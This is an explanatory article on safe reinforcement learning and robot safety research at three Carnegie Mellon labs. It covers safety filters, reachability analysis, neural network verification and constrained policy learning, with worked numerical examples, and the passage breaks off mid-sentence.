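# Safe reinforcement learning and safe robot control at Carnegie Mellon University

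## The three laboratories and the problem they share

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that aims to let machines learn by trial and error without doing harm. A robot arm that learns to pack boxes by trying out motions will sooner or later try one that strikes the person beside it. Three groups at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh work on this problem: Ding Zhao's Safe AI Lab, Changliu Liu's Intelligent Control Lab, and Andrea Bajcsy's Interactive and Trustworthy Robotics Lab (Intent Lab).

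Zhao is an associate professor of mechanical engineering with a courtesy post in the CMU Robotics Institute. The CMU Safe AI Lab gives its mission as trustworthy AI for critical applications, and it works mainly on transport and healthcare. From June 2021 to May 2026, the US National Science Foundation funded Zhao's research on how to test such systems. According to the project's summary on CPS-VO, a website for research on computer-controlled physical systems, testing is difficult because a safety-critical machine must fail so rarely that tests under natural conditions produce hardly any failures to study. Liu is an associate professor in the Robotics Institute, part of the university's school of computer science. The Intelligent Control Lab builds robots that work alongside people, and Lindahl (2025) describes Liu's aim as lifelong safety in uncertain surroundings, partly through "safe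 guardians" that adjust an existing system's actions when necessary. According to Intelligent Control Lab's *Professor Changliu Liu*, Liu also co-founded a yearly contest in neural network verification, which means proving that a network's outputs stay within given bounds.

Bajcsy, an assistant professor in the same institute, studies robots that interact with people. The Intent Lab combines control theory and game theory with deep learning, and runs experiments with human participants. In October 2026 Bajcsy won one of that year's 20 Packard Fellowships, which provides $985,834 in unrestricted funding over five years. According to *Bajcsy Awarded Packard Fellowship for Science and Engineering* (Kohlhaas, 2026), her research rests on the hypothesis that nuanced safety behaviour can emerge only from an equally nuanced representation of the world. A robot that represents the world only as a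 set of obstacles can do little more than avoid collisions. *What Does Safety Mean for Generalist Robots?* (Georgia Tech, 2026), the announcement of a talk by Bajcsy, gives examples of what such a robot would miss: fragile things need gentle handling, and overheated ones can burn or melt.

### Learning from reward

The state of a robot is the list of numbers that describes its situation at one moment. For a small wheeled robot four may be enough: two for position, one for speed and one for heading. A policy is the rule, often a neural network, by which the robot chooses its next action from what it senses. After each action the robot receives a reward, a number that its designers have defined to measure progress on the task. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy over many trials so as to raise the total. In symbols, it looks for the policy π that maximises

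J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ],

where R is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ and arriving in state sₜ₊₁, the sum runs over all time steps t, and E stands for the average over many runs. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Researchers call the whole model, with its states, actions, rewards and chances of moving from one state to another, a Markov decision process.

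This formula does not forbid any behavior. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023), a survey from Liu's group, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns a high reward by driving fast and so becomes more likely to hit someone. Subtracting a penalty for collisions may not prevent this, because the reward for speed can outweigh the penalty. Suppose that hurrying gains 10 points in every run and causes a crash, with a penalty of 1,000 points, in one run out of 200. Crashes then subtract an average of 5 points per run, so hurrying still raises the average score. With a far larger penalty, the robot may learn to stand still.

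In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) instead put what people value into the reward and turn what people need, such as not being injured, into constraints that must hold at all times.

### When it is already too late

A robot moving at 1 m/s, whose brakes can slow it by 2 m/s every second, needs 0.25 m to stop. This distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration, or 1²/(2 × 2). If the robot is heading straight towards a person who is standing still 0.2 m away, it has not hit them yet, but it will. Even under full braking, it reaches them about 0.28 seconds later, still moving at roughly 0.45 m/s.

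The failure set contains the states in which harm has already occurred, in this case contact. The unsafe set contains those states and every state from which the robot can no longer avoid failure. Whether a distance is safe therefore depends on the robot's speed. At 0.2 m and 1 m/s, the robot is in the unsafe set but not yet in the failure set. At 0.2 m and 0.5 m/s, it is in neither, because it needs only about 6 cm to stop.

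Bajcsy and Fisac consider this gap the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. Their example is a car on a highway that accelerates towards a traffic jam. It breaks no rule at that moment, but a few seconds later braking can no longer prevent a crash. The gap also exists for failures that don't depend on distance. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) describe a robot arm that yanks an open bag of sweets up by its bottom. Once the arm has pulled too fast, the sweets will spill even if it slows down.

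### Limits on average and limits at every step

The older and more common way of writing safety into the problem is the constrained Markov decision process. Alongside the reward it has a cost C, a number that goes up when something undesirable happens. The total J_C(π) adds up costs just as J(π) adds up rewards, and the task becomes

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the highest average cost that the designers will accept. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace the popularity of this version to its convenience. Because cost and reward have the same form, an algorithm can fold them into a single number with a weight on the cost, and many methods with known theoretical properties do so.

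A limit on average cost can allow rare but severe failures. Suppose the cost is 1 for every time step that a robot spends pressed against a person, and d is 1. One policy brushes against someone for a single step in each of 100 runs. Another touches no one in 98 runs but pins a person against a wall for 50 steps in each of the other two. Both policies have an average cost of 1, so both meet the limit. Discounting can also hide harm that happens late in a run. With γ at 0.99, a collision at step 300 counts for only about a twentieth as much as one at the start.

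A state-wise constraint removes the averaging. It requires

C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ≤ w at every step t,

with w as the highest cost allowed in any single step. If w is 0, both policies fail the test. Zhao and colleagues argue that many real limits have this form, and mention a robot holding a glass, which may let go only when the glass rests on a stable surface. A good record over the previous hundred glasses does not excuse dropping this one. The same idea appears in recent work in a slightly different notation: *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a function h of the state to stay at or below zero at all times.

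The two versions are closely related. If each step in the failure set has an undiscounted cost of 1, the average total cost is at least the probability of failing during a run, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to connect different kinds of constraint. A limit of d = 0.01 therefore allows failure in at most one run out of 100. Setting d to zero turns the average limit into a state-wise one, because nonnegative costs can average zero only if they are zero in practically every run. However, a learning program estimates the average from a finite number of runs, and a few thousand runs without a failure are not enough to distinguish a true failure rate of zero from one in a million.

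State-wise limits also fit badly with reinforcement learning, because the robot learns by trial and error. The Intelligent Control Lab's *State-wise Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* points out that an autonomous vehicle cannot tolerate even one malfunction. Zhao and colleagues therefore distinguish methods that are safe only once learning has finished from methods that are safe throughout. Methods that are safe throughout typically need to start with a model of the surroundings or a policy already known to be safe, and they explore less.

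### The safety filter

Satisfying a constraint at the current step does not guarantee that the robot can satisfy it at the next one. At 0.2 m, the braking robot still satisfies its constraint, but no action will keep it satisfied. The controller has to keep the robot out of the unsafe set, and it can be a separate program from the one that does the task.

A safety filter is a program that checks each action of a base policy, the policy that does the task, and replaces the action when it would lead to harm. The base policy can be a network trained on rewards, a network that imitates human demonstrations, or a person with a joystick. Bajcsy, in *Safety and Uncertainty*, a 2025 university lecture, names four ingredients for building a filter: the states, a model of how they change, a model of whatever may act against the robot, and the failure set. From these, reachability analysis computes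 the unsafe set and the best evasive action in each state. Leaving out the opponent for the moment, the computation comes down to solving the safety Bellman equation:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

Here s is the current state, a is any action available to the robot, and f(s, a) is the next state according to the model. The margin ℓ(s) is negative inside the failure set and positive outside it; for collisions it is usually a distance. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will encounter from now on if it does everything it can to stay safe. The maximum selects the best evasive action, and the minimum then takes the smaller of the current margin and the smallest future margin. Because V appears on both sides, a computer can solve for it by setting V equal to ℓ everywhere, then repeatedly replacing V with the right-hand side until the values settle.

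For the braking robot, the margin is the distance x to the person, the best action is full braking, and V = x − v²/4, where v is the speed. At 1 m/s and a distance of 1 m, V is 0.75, so the robot could still stop with 75 cm to spare. At 0.25 m, V is zero. At 0.2 m, the margin is still positive, but V is −0.05 because the robot would need another 5 cm to stop in time.

As long as V is positive, the robot can still be kept safe, and the filter lets the base policy act freely. When V falls to about zero, the filter takes over and applies the action that leads to the highest V. It must not wait for a clearly negative value, because by then the robot is in the unsafe set. Even waiting for zero can be too late, because the filter checks V only at intervals. Suppose it checks ten times a second and finds the robot at 0.3 m, where V is 0.05. It allows the action, and a tenth of a second later the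 robot is at 0.2 m, where no action can keep it safe. The filter therefore needs to take over while V is still slightly positive, or check the state that an action leads to before allowing it.

Sudden takeovers also make the robot's motion jerky. Bajcsy describes a gentler filter that selects the action closest to the base policy's choice while keeping the next value of V from falling below a fixed fraction of the current one. With that fraction at 0.8 and the robot 0.5 m away at 1 m/s, V is 0.25 and may drop no lower than 0.2 in the next step. Continuing at 1 m/s for a tenth of a second would lower V to 0.15, so the filter brakes at just under half strength.

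All of this depends on the accuracy of the model f. If the floor is wet and the brakes manage 1.5 m/s² instead of 2, the robot needs 0.33 m to stop, so it can no longer stop in time from the state at 0.3 m that the filter passed as safe. People are harder to model than brakes. If the person may walk towards the robot at 1 m/s, the robot must allow another half metre, because it takes half a second to stop. Reachability analysis handles this by assuming the worst possible movement at each step. Bajcsy and Fisac concede that this assumption often makes robots too cautious even in ordinary encounters, and they list a good model of human behaviour among the open problems.

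Computing V on a grid also becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. A grid with 100 points for each of four variables has 100 million cells. At the same resolution, an arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, would need 10²⁸ cells. Neural networks can approximate V when a grid would be too large, but Notre Dame's *Scaling Robot Safety in the Age of Humanoids and Generative AI* (2026), which announces a lecture by Liu, notes that they raise new questions about correctness and how well the results carry over to new situations.

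### What would count as evidence

A mathematical proof must cover every state in a stated range, including states nobody thought to test, and it applies to the real robot only if the robot behaves as the proof assumes. Liu's group works towards such proofs using network verification and the safety index, a number that the controller must reduce whenever it is above zero.

Simulation can test policies that are far too complex to prove safe, but the simulator has to include the situations in which a policy fails, and the tester has to see enough of them. Showing with 95% confidence that a car fails in fewer than one run in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. Importance sampling can reduce that number by simulating rare events more often than they occur and weighting the results to correct for it.

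Trials on physical robots test whether a method still works under conditions the models leave out, such as slippery floors, bad camera images and people who step the wrong way. These trials are slow, so researchers run few of them, and even fifty without a failure are compatible, at the same confidence level, with a true failure rate of nearly 6%. Physical trials matter most for filters that learn their model of the world from camera images, as Bajcsy's latent safety filters do. Nakamura and colleagues write that even a perfectly computed filter of this kind would give an assurance only with respect to its training data.

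## Mathematical proof: safe controllers and verified neural networks

Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka introduced the safe set algorithm in 2014. The designer writes a formula by hand instead of computing the unsafe set on a grid. The formula gives a safety index φ for every state. Whenever φ is zero or more, the controller must choose an action that makes φ fall at a rate of at least η, a positive constant. While φ is negative, the base policy can act freely.

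### Designing the safety index

To prevent collisions, a designer might first try φ = d_min − d, where d is the distance to the person and d_min is the smallest acceptable distance. This index does not work, because brakes change a robot's speed before they change its position. When a robot approaching at 1 m/s reaches d_min, φ is rising at 1 m/s, and no amount of braking can make it fall at that instant. The index therefore needs a term for speed:

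φ = d_min − d − k·ḋ

Here ḋ is the rate of change of the distance, which is negative while the robot approaches, and k is a constant that the designer chooses.

Suppose the robot starts outside d_min and the rule keeps φ at or below zero. If the distance ever shrinks to d_min, φ equals −k·ḋ at that moment, so ḋ must be zero or positive, which means the robot is no longer getting closer. The argument assumes that the controller can always find an action that obeys the rule, and the value of k affects whether it can.

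Take the braking robot again, heading straight for a person who stands still. If v is its speed and b its deceleration, then ḋ is −v and φ changes at the rate v − k·b. The rule becomes

b ≥ (v + η) / k.

At 1 m/s, with η at 0.5 and k at 0.5, the robot has to brake at 3 m/s². It can brake at no more than 2 m/s², so no action satisfies the rule and the guarantee fails. With k at 1, it has to brake at only 1.5 m/s², which is within its limit. Any k of at least 0.75 works at this speed and below. A larger k also makes the robot more cautious. With k at 1, φ reaches zero when the robot is still 1 m short of d_min, although it needs only 0.25 m to stop.

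The original 2014 proof that a suitable action always exists assumed unlimited control. *Robot Safe Interaction System for Intelligent Industrial Co-Robots* (2018) adds the missing condition that whenever φ is zero, some action within the robot's limits must lower it, for any human movement within a known bound. The right index also depends on which quantity the controller commands. Some industrial robots take commands in jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. *Safe Interactive Industrial Robots using Jerk-based Safe Set Algorithm* (2022) designs a new index for them.

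Of the actions that obey the rule, the controller picks the one closest to the base policy's choice. For robots whose equations of motion have a suitable form, *SERoCS* (2018) reduces the rule to a linear limit on the action, so a standard solver can find the closest permitted action quickly. The limit consists of the margin η, a correction for the person's motion and a correction for the robot's inertia.

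### Doing without equations of motion

Many robots have a good simulator but no usable set of equations. Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, need only a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. (The first author is Weiye Zhao of Liu's group, not Ding Zhao.) The filter tries an action in the simulator, computes φ for the resulting state and resets the simulator. It accepts the action if

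φ(next state) ≤ max{ φ(current state) − η, 0 }.

If the base policy's action fails this test, the filter searches outwards from it in several random directions, doubling its step each time until it reaches an acceptable action. It then repeatedly halves the gap between the last rejected action and the first accepted one to locate the boundary to any desired precision. It chooses the boundary point closest to the original action. If no direction leads to an acceptable action, the filter samples the whole range of actions on a finer and finer grid.

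The proof has two steps. First, if k and the other constants in φ satisfy a design rule, an acceptable action exists in every state. For the simplest form of the index, where η is zero, k must be at least the top speed divided by the strongest braking. For the braking robot, k must therefore be at least 0.5 if the top speed is 1 m/s. Second, the search finds an acceptable action in a finite number of tries if such actions fill a region rather than being isolated points. Together, these steps mean that a robot that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

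The theorem covers robots that move on a flat surface, with the robot and the obstacles treated as circles. Speeds and accelerations must have known limits, and the robot must be able to produce every combination of acceleration and turning relative to the obstacle within its stated range. The current state and action must fully determine the next state. At most one obstacle may be critical at a time, so the theorem does not cover a robot squeezing between two people in a corridor.

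This first theorem also assumes that the controller reacts instantly. In a small simulation with time steps of a hundredth of a second, actions chosen as if time were continuous let the index jump to a large positive value. A second theorem therefore limits the length of a time step and adds a safety margin larger than the distance the robot can close in one step. It also guarantees that a robot starting in an unsafe state returns to the safe set in finite time. The filter needs an extra routine for this guarantee, because a robot could otherwise circle an obstacle at a constant distance forever.

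Zhao and colleagues tested the filter with a reinforcement learning program as the base policy in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot drives to a goal or pushes a box while avoiding hazards or pillars. Across eight versions of the tasks, with five training runs each, the filter allowed no violations, even during training. The robot earned on average 95% of the reward of three other safe learning methods, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. Two of those methods try to keep the average penalty for violations within a limit, which the experimenters set to zero. In one task with four hazards, these two still incurred 58% and 33% of the penalty of a learner with no safety measures.

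The filter reduced the reward in some tasks. When the robot had to push a box past four hazards, it earned only 73% of the unconstrained learner's reward. A larger k gave the filter more acceptable actions but lowered the reward, so the best k is the smallest one that satisfies the design rule. The filter also prevented all violations for a simulated four-legged robot with 12 control inputs, but each search took an average of 0.46 seconds without parallel computing, which is far too slow for a walking robot. The searches in different directions can run in parallel.

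In all these experiments, the robot moved in the same simulator that the filter queried, so the filter had a perfect model. The zero violations therefore confirm that the theorem and the code work when the assumptions hold. They don't show how much model error the filter can tolerate.

### How to verify a network

Neural network verification can check the base policy itself, which a safety filter does not do. The user specifies a set of inputs, usually as a range for each input, and a limit on the output. A verification program then computes bounds on each layer's values from the bounds on the previous layer, and compares the output bounds with the limit.

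Take a tiny network that steers a robot back to the middle of its lane. Its input x is the robot's sideways offset, from −1 to 1 m, and its output y is the sideways speed of the correction, which must not exceed 1.5 m/s. Between them are two ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂.

Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2. The upper bound is above 1.5, so the program cannot prove the property. It has not found an input that breaks the limit either, so it returns "unknown". The network is in fact safe, since y is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1. The bound is loose because the calculation treats the two units as independent, although they can never both be positive.

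One remedy is to split the input set. For x between −1 and 0, h₁ is zero and h₂ is at most 1, so y is at most 1. The same bound holds for x between 0 and 1, which proves the property. Another remedy is to keep track of how each unit depends on x. For x between −1 and 1, the output of each ReLU unit never rises above the straight line joining its values at the two ends of that range. This gives h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the program adds these bounds, x cancels out, giving y ≤ 1 without splitting.

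In larger networks the straight-line bounds are rarely exact, so the leading tools combine them with splitting the problem into cases. Each ReLU unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰). Good bounds let a tool discard most cases without examining each one, but no known method is fast on every network.

### Tools and competitions

Liu and several co-authors compared the early methods in a survey, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2021), and implemented them in NeuralVerification.jl, a package for the Julia programming language designed mainly for teaching rather than speed. Wei, Marzari and colleagues (2024) present a faster successor from Liu's lab in *ModelVerification.jl*. It accepts ordinary layered networks, the convolutional and residual networks common in image recognition, and neural ODEs, which describe change in continuous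 time. It can check whether outputs stay within a given region and find the parts of the input set that lead to unsafe outputs. It can also handle all the blends between a set of images, which is useful for shadows, rain or fog.

Wei and colleagues used ModelVerification.jl to check whether two residual networks would still classify 100 small photographs correctly after a black square of 6 by 6 pixels was placed on each. The tool reached a definite answer every time. The smaller network, with 112,000 parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), passed for 54 images, and its checks took 94 seconds in total. The larger network had 11,000 more parameters but twice as many residual blocks. It passed for 72 images, and its checks took 1,086 seconds, over eleven times as long.

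The comparison with other tools used ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. On one property, ModelVerification.jl took an average of 3.34 seconds per network, while the top three tools of the 2023 competition took 8.37 seconds (α,β-CROWN), 9.12 seconds (PyRAT) and 13.60 seconds (Marabou). Wei and colleagues took the other tools' times from the competition's records rather than rerunning the tools. ModelVerification.jl's lead is also out of date. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, PyRAT needed between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds for each of the first 45 ACAS Xu problems, this time on a machine with a graphics processor.

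Liu co-founded VNN-COMP and co-wrote the reports on the 2021 and 2023 contests, but not the report on the 2026 contest. ModelVerification.jl did not compete in 2026. α,β-CROWN won that year, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

The largest network in the contest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it. These properties concern small changes to particular photographs, affecting anywhere from a single pixel to the whole image. The same tool solved only 38 of 60 much harder problems with seven-layer image networks. Difficulty therefore depends on the network's structure and the size of the input set as well as on the number of parameters.

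Some of the proved properties are very narrow. Ding Zhao and colleagues contributed 100 problems about whether an indoor robot still recognises an object when its camera moves slightly. The best tools solved 99 of them, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Verification tools are programs and can have bugs themselves. Of the 13 tools in the contest, eight returned at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, did so 94 times. Ladner and colleagues name a long-term goal of requiring tools to produce proofs of their positive results, which a separate program could then check.

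### Verifying a learned safety function

In robot control, verification can fix a weakness of reachability analysis. When a neural network approximates the safety value V, even a small error can make it classify an unsafe state as safe. If the network classifies the braking robot as safe when it is moving at 1 m/s and is 0.24 m from the person, slightly less than its stopping distance, a filter that relies on the network will let the robot hit the person.

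In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024), Yang, Hu and colleagues from Liu's lab and Tsinghua University train such networks and then prove them correct. They must prove that every state the network counts as safe satisfies the safety constraint, and that the control policy leads from it to another state the network counts as safe. If both hold, the robot can never leave the safe region. To check these properties, the researchers join the safety network, the control policy and a model of the robot's motion into one large network and verify it. The verification must cover the entire range of states, which is a much stronger requirement than stability around a few photographs.

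Training has three stages. The network first learns an approximate V from random states. A fast search then looks for many counterexamples at once, and the network trains on those. When the search finds hardly any more, an exact verifier either proves both properties or returns another counterexample for further training.

Yang and colleagues identify three obstacles. The first is that counterexamples are rare and hard to find in spaces with many dimensions, so the researchers search along the boundary of the safe region. The second is that training on counterexamples tends to shrink that region, sometimes until it disappears. A robot with an empty safe region would satisfy both properties but could do nothing, so they add a penalty that brings wrongly excluded states back in. The third is computing time, since verifying a fairly small network for a system with four state variables can take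 more than two hours. To reduce this time, they train the networks to have fewer distinct linear pieces, so the verifier has fewer cases to check.

The method produced verified safety functions for all nine of its control tasks, which have two to six state variables. Liu's lab also entered a version of these tasks in VNN-COMP as a set of 12 problems, with networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. In 2026 three tools solved all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. The even split fits the design of the set, which pairs a roughly trained network with a refined one for each task. But these networks are tens of thousands of times smaller than the largest image classifier in the contest, and a seven-joint arm has 14 state variables, more than twice as many as any of these tasks.

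### When the robot differs from its model

The main objection to all these proofs is that they cover a model of the robot, not the robot itself. A partial answer is to prove safety for a range of models. On a wet floor, the braking robot can decelerate at only 1.5 m/s². With k at 1 and η at 0.5, the rule requires exactly 1.5 m/s² at a speed of 1 m/s, so the guarantee still holds. With k at 0.75, it requires 2 m/s², and the guarantee fails. The designer therefore has to choose k for the weakest braking the robot may have, and accept that the robot will start braking earlier.

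People add uncertainty. If the person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the distance shrinks at 2 m/s, and even with k at 1 the robot would have to brake at 2.5 m/s². Liu's work on industrial robots puts a range around the estimate of the person's position and motion, and requires an action that is safe for the whole range. *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) uses a range of three standard deviations either side of the predicted behaviour. For a single normally distributed quantity, the actual value falls outside such a range about once in 370 predictions. If the robot makes ten predictions a second, the person's behaviour could fall outside the range within a minute. Most such moments would end without a collision, but the proof does not cover them.

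Errors in the model of the robot are harder to bound when that model is a simulator or a trained network. Yang and colleagues use a trained network to represent the robot's motion, so their proof applies to a physical robot only if someone can bound the difference between the network's predictions and the robot's actual motion. Zhao and colleagues leave both random disturbances and the errors of learned simulators to future work. A bound on the model's error has to come from measurements on the robot, and a finite number of measurements cannot rule out a larger error in an untested state.

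## Simulated tests: constrained learning and rare driving accidents

Many policies are too complex to prove safe, so Ding Zhao's lab tests them in simulation. The lab trains a policy under a limit on the average penalty for unsafe behavior, then measures how well the simulated robot keeps to that limit. Collisions in a simulator hurt no one, so researchers can run far more trials than with physical robots.

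### The price of a collision

Most methods for training under such a limit are Lagrangian, which means that they put a price λ on cost. The policy learns to maximise

J(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d),

where J is the average reward, J_C the average cost and d the limit. Meanwhile, the program raises λ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The price tends to lag behind. While it is too low, the robot keeps hitting things, and when it is too high, the robot neglects its task. Every change in λ also changes the quantity that the policy has to maximise, which can make training unstable.

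In *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022) calculate the penalty weight directly instead of adjusting it by trial and error. (The first author of this paper and of three others below is Zuxin Liu of Zhao's lab, not Changliu Liu.) Their algorithm, CVPO, alternates between two steps.

The first, the E-step, works out how often the robot should choose each action. The program takes a batch of states from its stored experience and samples several actions for each state from the current policy. Two networks estimate the total reward Q_r and the total cost Q_c that will follow each action. The program then gives each action a new probability:

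q(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp( (Q_r(s,a) − λ·Q_c(s,a)) / η )

Here η controls how strongly the new probabilities favour the better actions. The program finds λ and η by solving a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can do reliably. The solution keeps the average cost within the limit and the new probabilities close to the old ones.

Suppose a robot can pass a person quickly or slowly. Passing quickly has an estimated reward of 10 and a cost of 2, while passing slowly has a reward of 6 and no cost. The current policy chooses each half the time, the cost limit is 0.5, and η is fixed at 2 for simplicity. With no penalty on cost, the formula would give the quick pass a probability of 88%, for an average cost of 1.76. With a penalty of about 3.1 per unit of cost, the probability falls to 25% and the average cost falls to the limit of 0.5.

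In the second step, the M-step, the policy network learns to reproduce these probabilities, much as an image classifier learns from labelled pictures. The program also limits how far the policy may change in one round. If this limit is tighter than the corresponding limit in the E-step, and the previous policy met the cost limit, the next E-step can always find probabilities that meet the cost limit, even after a bad update. This guarantee depends on accurate cost estimates, which Liu and colleagues hope to improve in future work.

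The proven bound on the new policy's cost is loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 0.001 on the policy's change, the bound allows the cost to exceed d by about 540 times δ, where δ is the most that a single step under the new policy can change the expected cost in any state.

The experiments compared CVPO with six other safe methods, five of them Lagrangian, on five simulated tasks. In these tasks, a robot drove around a circle without leaving a safe zone or looked for goal buttons among fixed or moving obstacles. CVPO committed 100 to 1,000 times fewer violations in total to reach the same reward as methods that discard their data after each update. Part of this advantage comes from reusing old data, which reduces the number of trials and therefore collisions. CVPO also kept to the cost limit better than the three Lagrangian methods that reuse data, which are a fairer comparison.

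Liu and colleagues also found that at least three quarters of CVPO's recorded costs in the last fifth of training were below the limit. They infer that the method satisfies the constraint in each state rather than on average, but that doesn't follow. Up to a quarter of the costs may be above the limit, and a run within the limit can still contain collisions unless the limit is zero.

### False observations

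All of this assumes that the robot observes its surroundings correctly. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tested policies that receive slightly false readings. An attacking program could shift each number in the policy's input by a small amount, but it could not change the robot or its surroundings.

One attack chooses the false reading that leads to the highest expected cost, and the other chooses the false reading that leads to the highest expected reward. The second attack can also make a policy unsafe, because a policy that already gets as much reward as it can within the cost limit can get more only by breaking the limit. This attack is harder to notice because the robot seems to be doing its task well.

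In one task, a simulated car earned reward for driving fast between two boundaries and incurred a cost when it crossed them or broke a speed limit. A policy trained with a Lagrangian method had an average cost of 0.16 per run. When either attack shifted the readings by at most 0.05, the cost rose to 184 and the reward rose from 561 to 625. Training the policy with random noise in its readings barely changed the cost. Other algorithms, including CVPO, were also unsafe under strong attacks.

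The defence is to train the policy under attack, starting with small shifts and gradually increasing them. For the fast car, this cut the cost under either attack to 0.04 or less, and the reward without an attack fell by 10% or 11%, depending on which attack the training used. When the car had to drive in a circle, the defence cut the cost under the reward attack from 89 to 9 or 2, but the policy lost nearly 40% of its reward without an attack.

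The figure of 184 describes a worst case, because the attacks use the policy network itself to search for the most harmful reading at every step. Random errors of the same size raised the cost much less in most tasks. The attacks' search is only approximate, so a better one might find readings that still make the defended policies fail.

### Learning from recorded runs

The policies described so far learned by breaking the limit many times, which is acceptable only in a simulator. Offline learning avoids new trials by training on recorded runs. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that does this with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

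The network predicts the next action from the recent states and actions and from two running totals, the reward still to be earned and the cost still allowed. In training, both totals come from the rest of the recorded run. When the robot is in use, its operator sets them. If the operator asks for a reward of 80 at a cost of at most 10, and the first step earns 2 and costs 1, the totals for the next step are 78 and 9. Unlike a Lagrangian method, this lets the operator tighten the limit later without retraining the policy.

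The operator may also ask for a combination of reward and cost that the network can't achieve. Suppose the best recorded run with a cost of 10 or less earned 80, and the operator asks for 100 with the same cost limit. The network might then meet the reward target by exceeding the cost limit. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues add copies of the best safe runs to the training data and label them with impossible targets, so that the network learns to respond to such targets by imitating the best safe run.

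The researchers tested the transformer on five tasks with simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots. It stayed within the cost limit in every task and used 72% of the permitted cost on average. The only competing method that also stayed within the limit in every task imitated the safe runs, and its average score was 71, against 83 for the transformer. Without the relabelled copies, the transformer's average cost was 54% above the limit.

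Lagrangian methods did poorly on recorded data because they need accurate estimates of cost. To find the action with the highest reward, a program only has to rank the actions correctly, so adding the same error to every reward estimate does no harm. But the program compares estimated cost with a fixed limit. If the estimate is too low, the policy may exceed the limit, and if it is too high, the policy will be more cautious than the limit requires.

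The transformer did worse on a larger set of tasks. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collected more than 75,000 runs from 38 tasks in three simulators. In their main comparison of 23 representative tasks, the transformer's average cost exceeded the limit in 10, including all eight in which a robot had to reach goals or press buttons. A policy trained to imitate only safe runs exceeded the limit in four, but usually earned less reward.

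Researchers elsewhere have since built on both the data and the method. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same 38 tasks in its experiments, and *CORMA* (2026), which covers learning under several constraints at once, treats the Constrained Decision Transformer as the traditional approach.

### Limits on the worst step

Changliu Liu's group has worked to answer the objection that a limit on average cost permits rare disasters. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) provides a set of simulated tests for comparing methods fairly, with 11 kinds of robot, seven tasks and eight kinds of safety constraint. It includes seven safe learning methods and one that ignores safety, all using the same learning algorithm and the same small network, so differences in the results come from how each method handles safety. Three of the seven, including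 the Lagrangian one, have no theoretical guarantee of meeting the limit.

*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) limits the highest cost of any single step in a run, rather than the total cost. Learning algorithms are designed for totals, so the method expresses the highest cost as a total. For each step, it counts only the amount by which the cost exceeds the highest so far. If the costs in a run are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the counted amounts are 0.2, 0 and 0.3, which add up to the highest cost, 0.5. The algorithm can then limit this total while it improves the policy.

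The guarantee still concerns an average, here the average across runs of the highest cost in each run. If every step of contact has a cost of 1, the robot that pins a person against a wall for 50 steps in two runs out of 100 has an average highest cost of 0.02. A robot that brushes against someone for one step in every run has an average of 1. By this measure, the robot that pins people is safer.

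When the cost can only be 0 or 1, the average highest cost is the probability of any contact during a run. Limiting this probability is useful, but it does not limit how long the contact lasts. If the cost is the force of the contact, the guarantee is even weaker. A robot that hits someone with a force of 500 newtons in one run out of 1,000, and otherwise touches no one, has an average highest force of 0.5 newtons. The implicit safe set algorithm checks every action instead of relying on an average, but it must query an accurate simulator while the robot is moving.

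A later method from the group, *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), is designed to stay within the limit with high probability. In a simulated task with one pillar to avoid, its average cost was 0.027, compared with 0.052 for the 2023 method and 0.118 for a learner with no safety measures. With four pillars, its cost was 0.234, only slightly below the 2023 method's 0.251. A Lagrangian method that sets a separate penalty weight in each state did better, at 0.198, but no method reached zero.

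### Making rare accidents common

If a self-driving car has an accident with probability p per drive, n simulated drives will produce about np accidents, with a typical random variation of √(np). The relative error is therefore about

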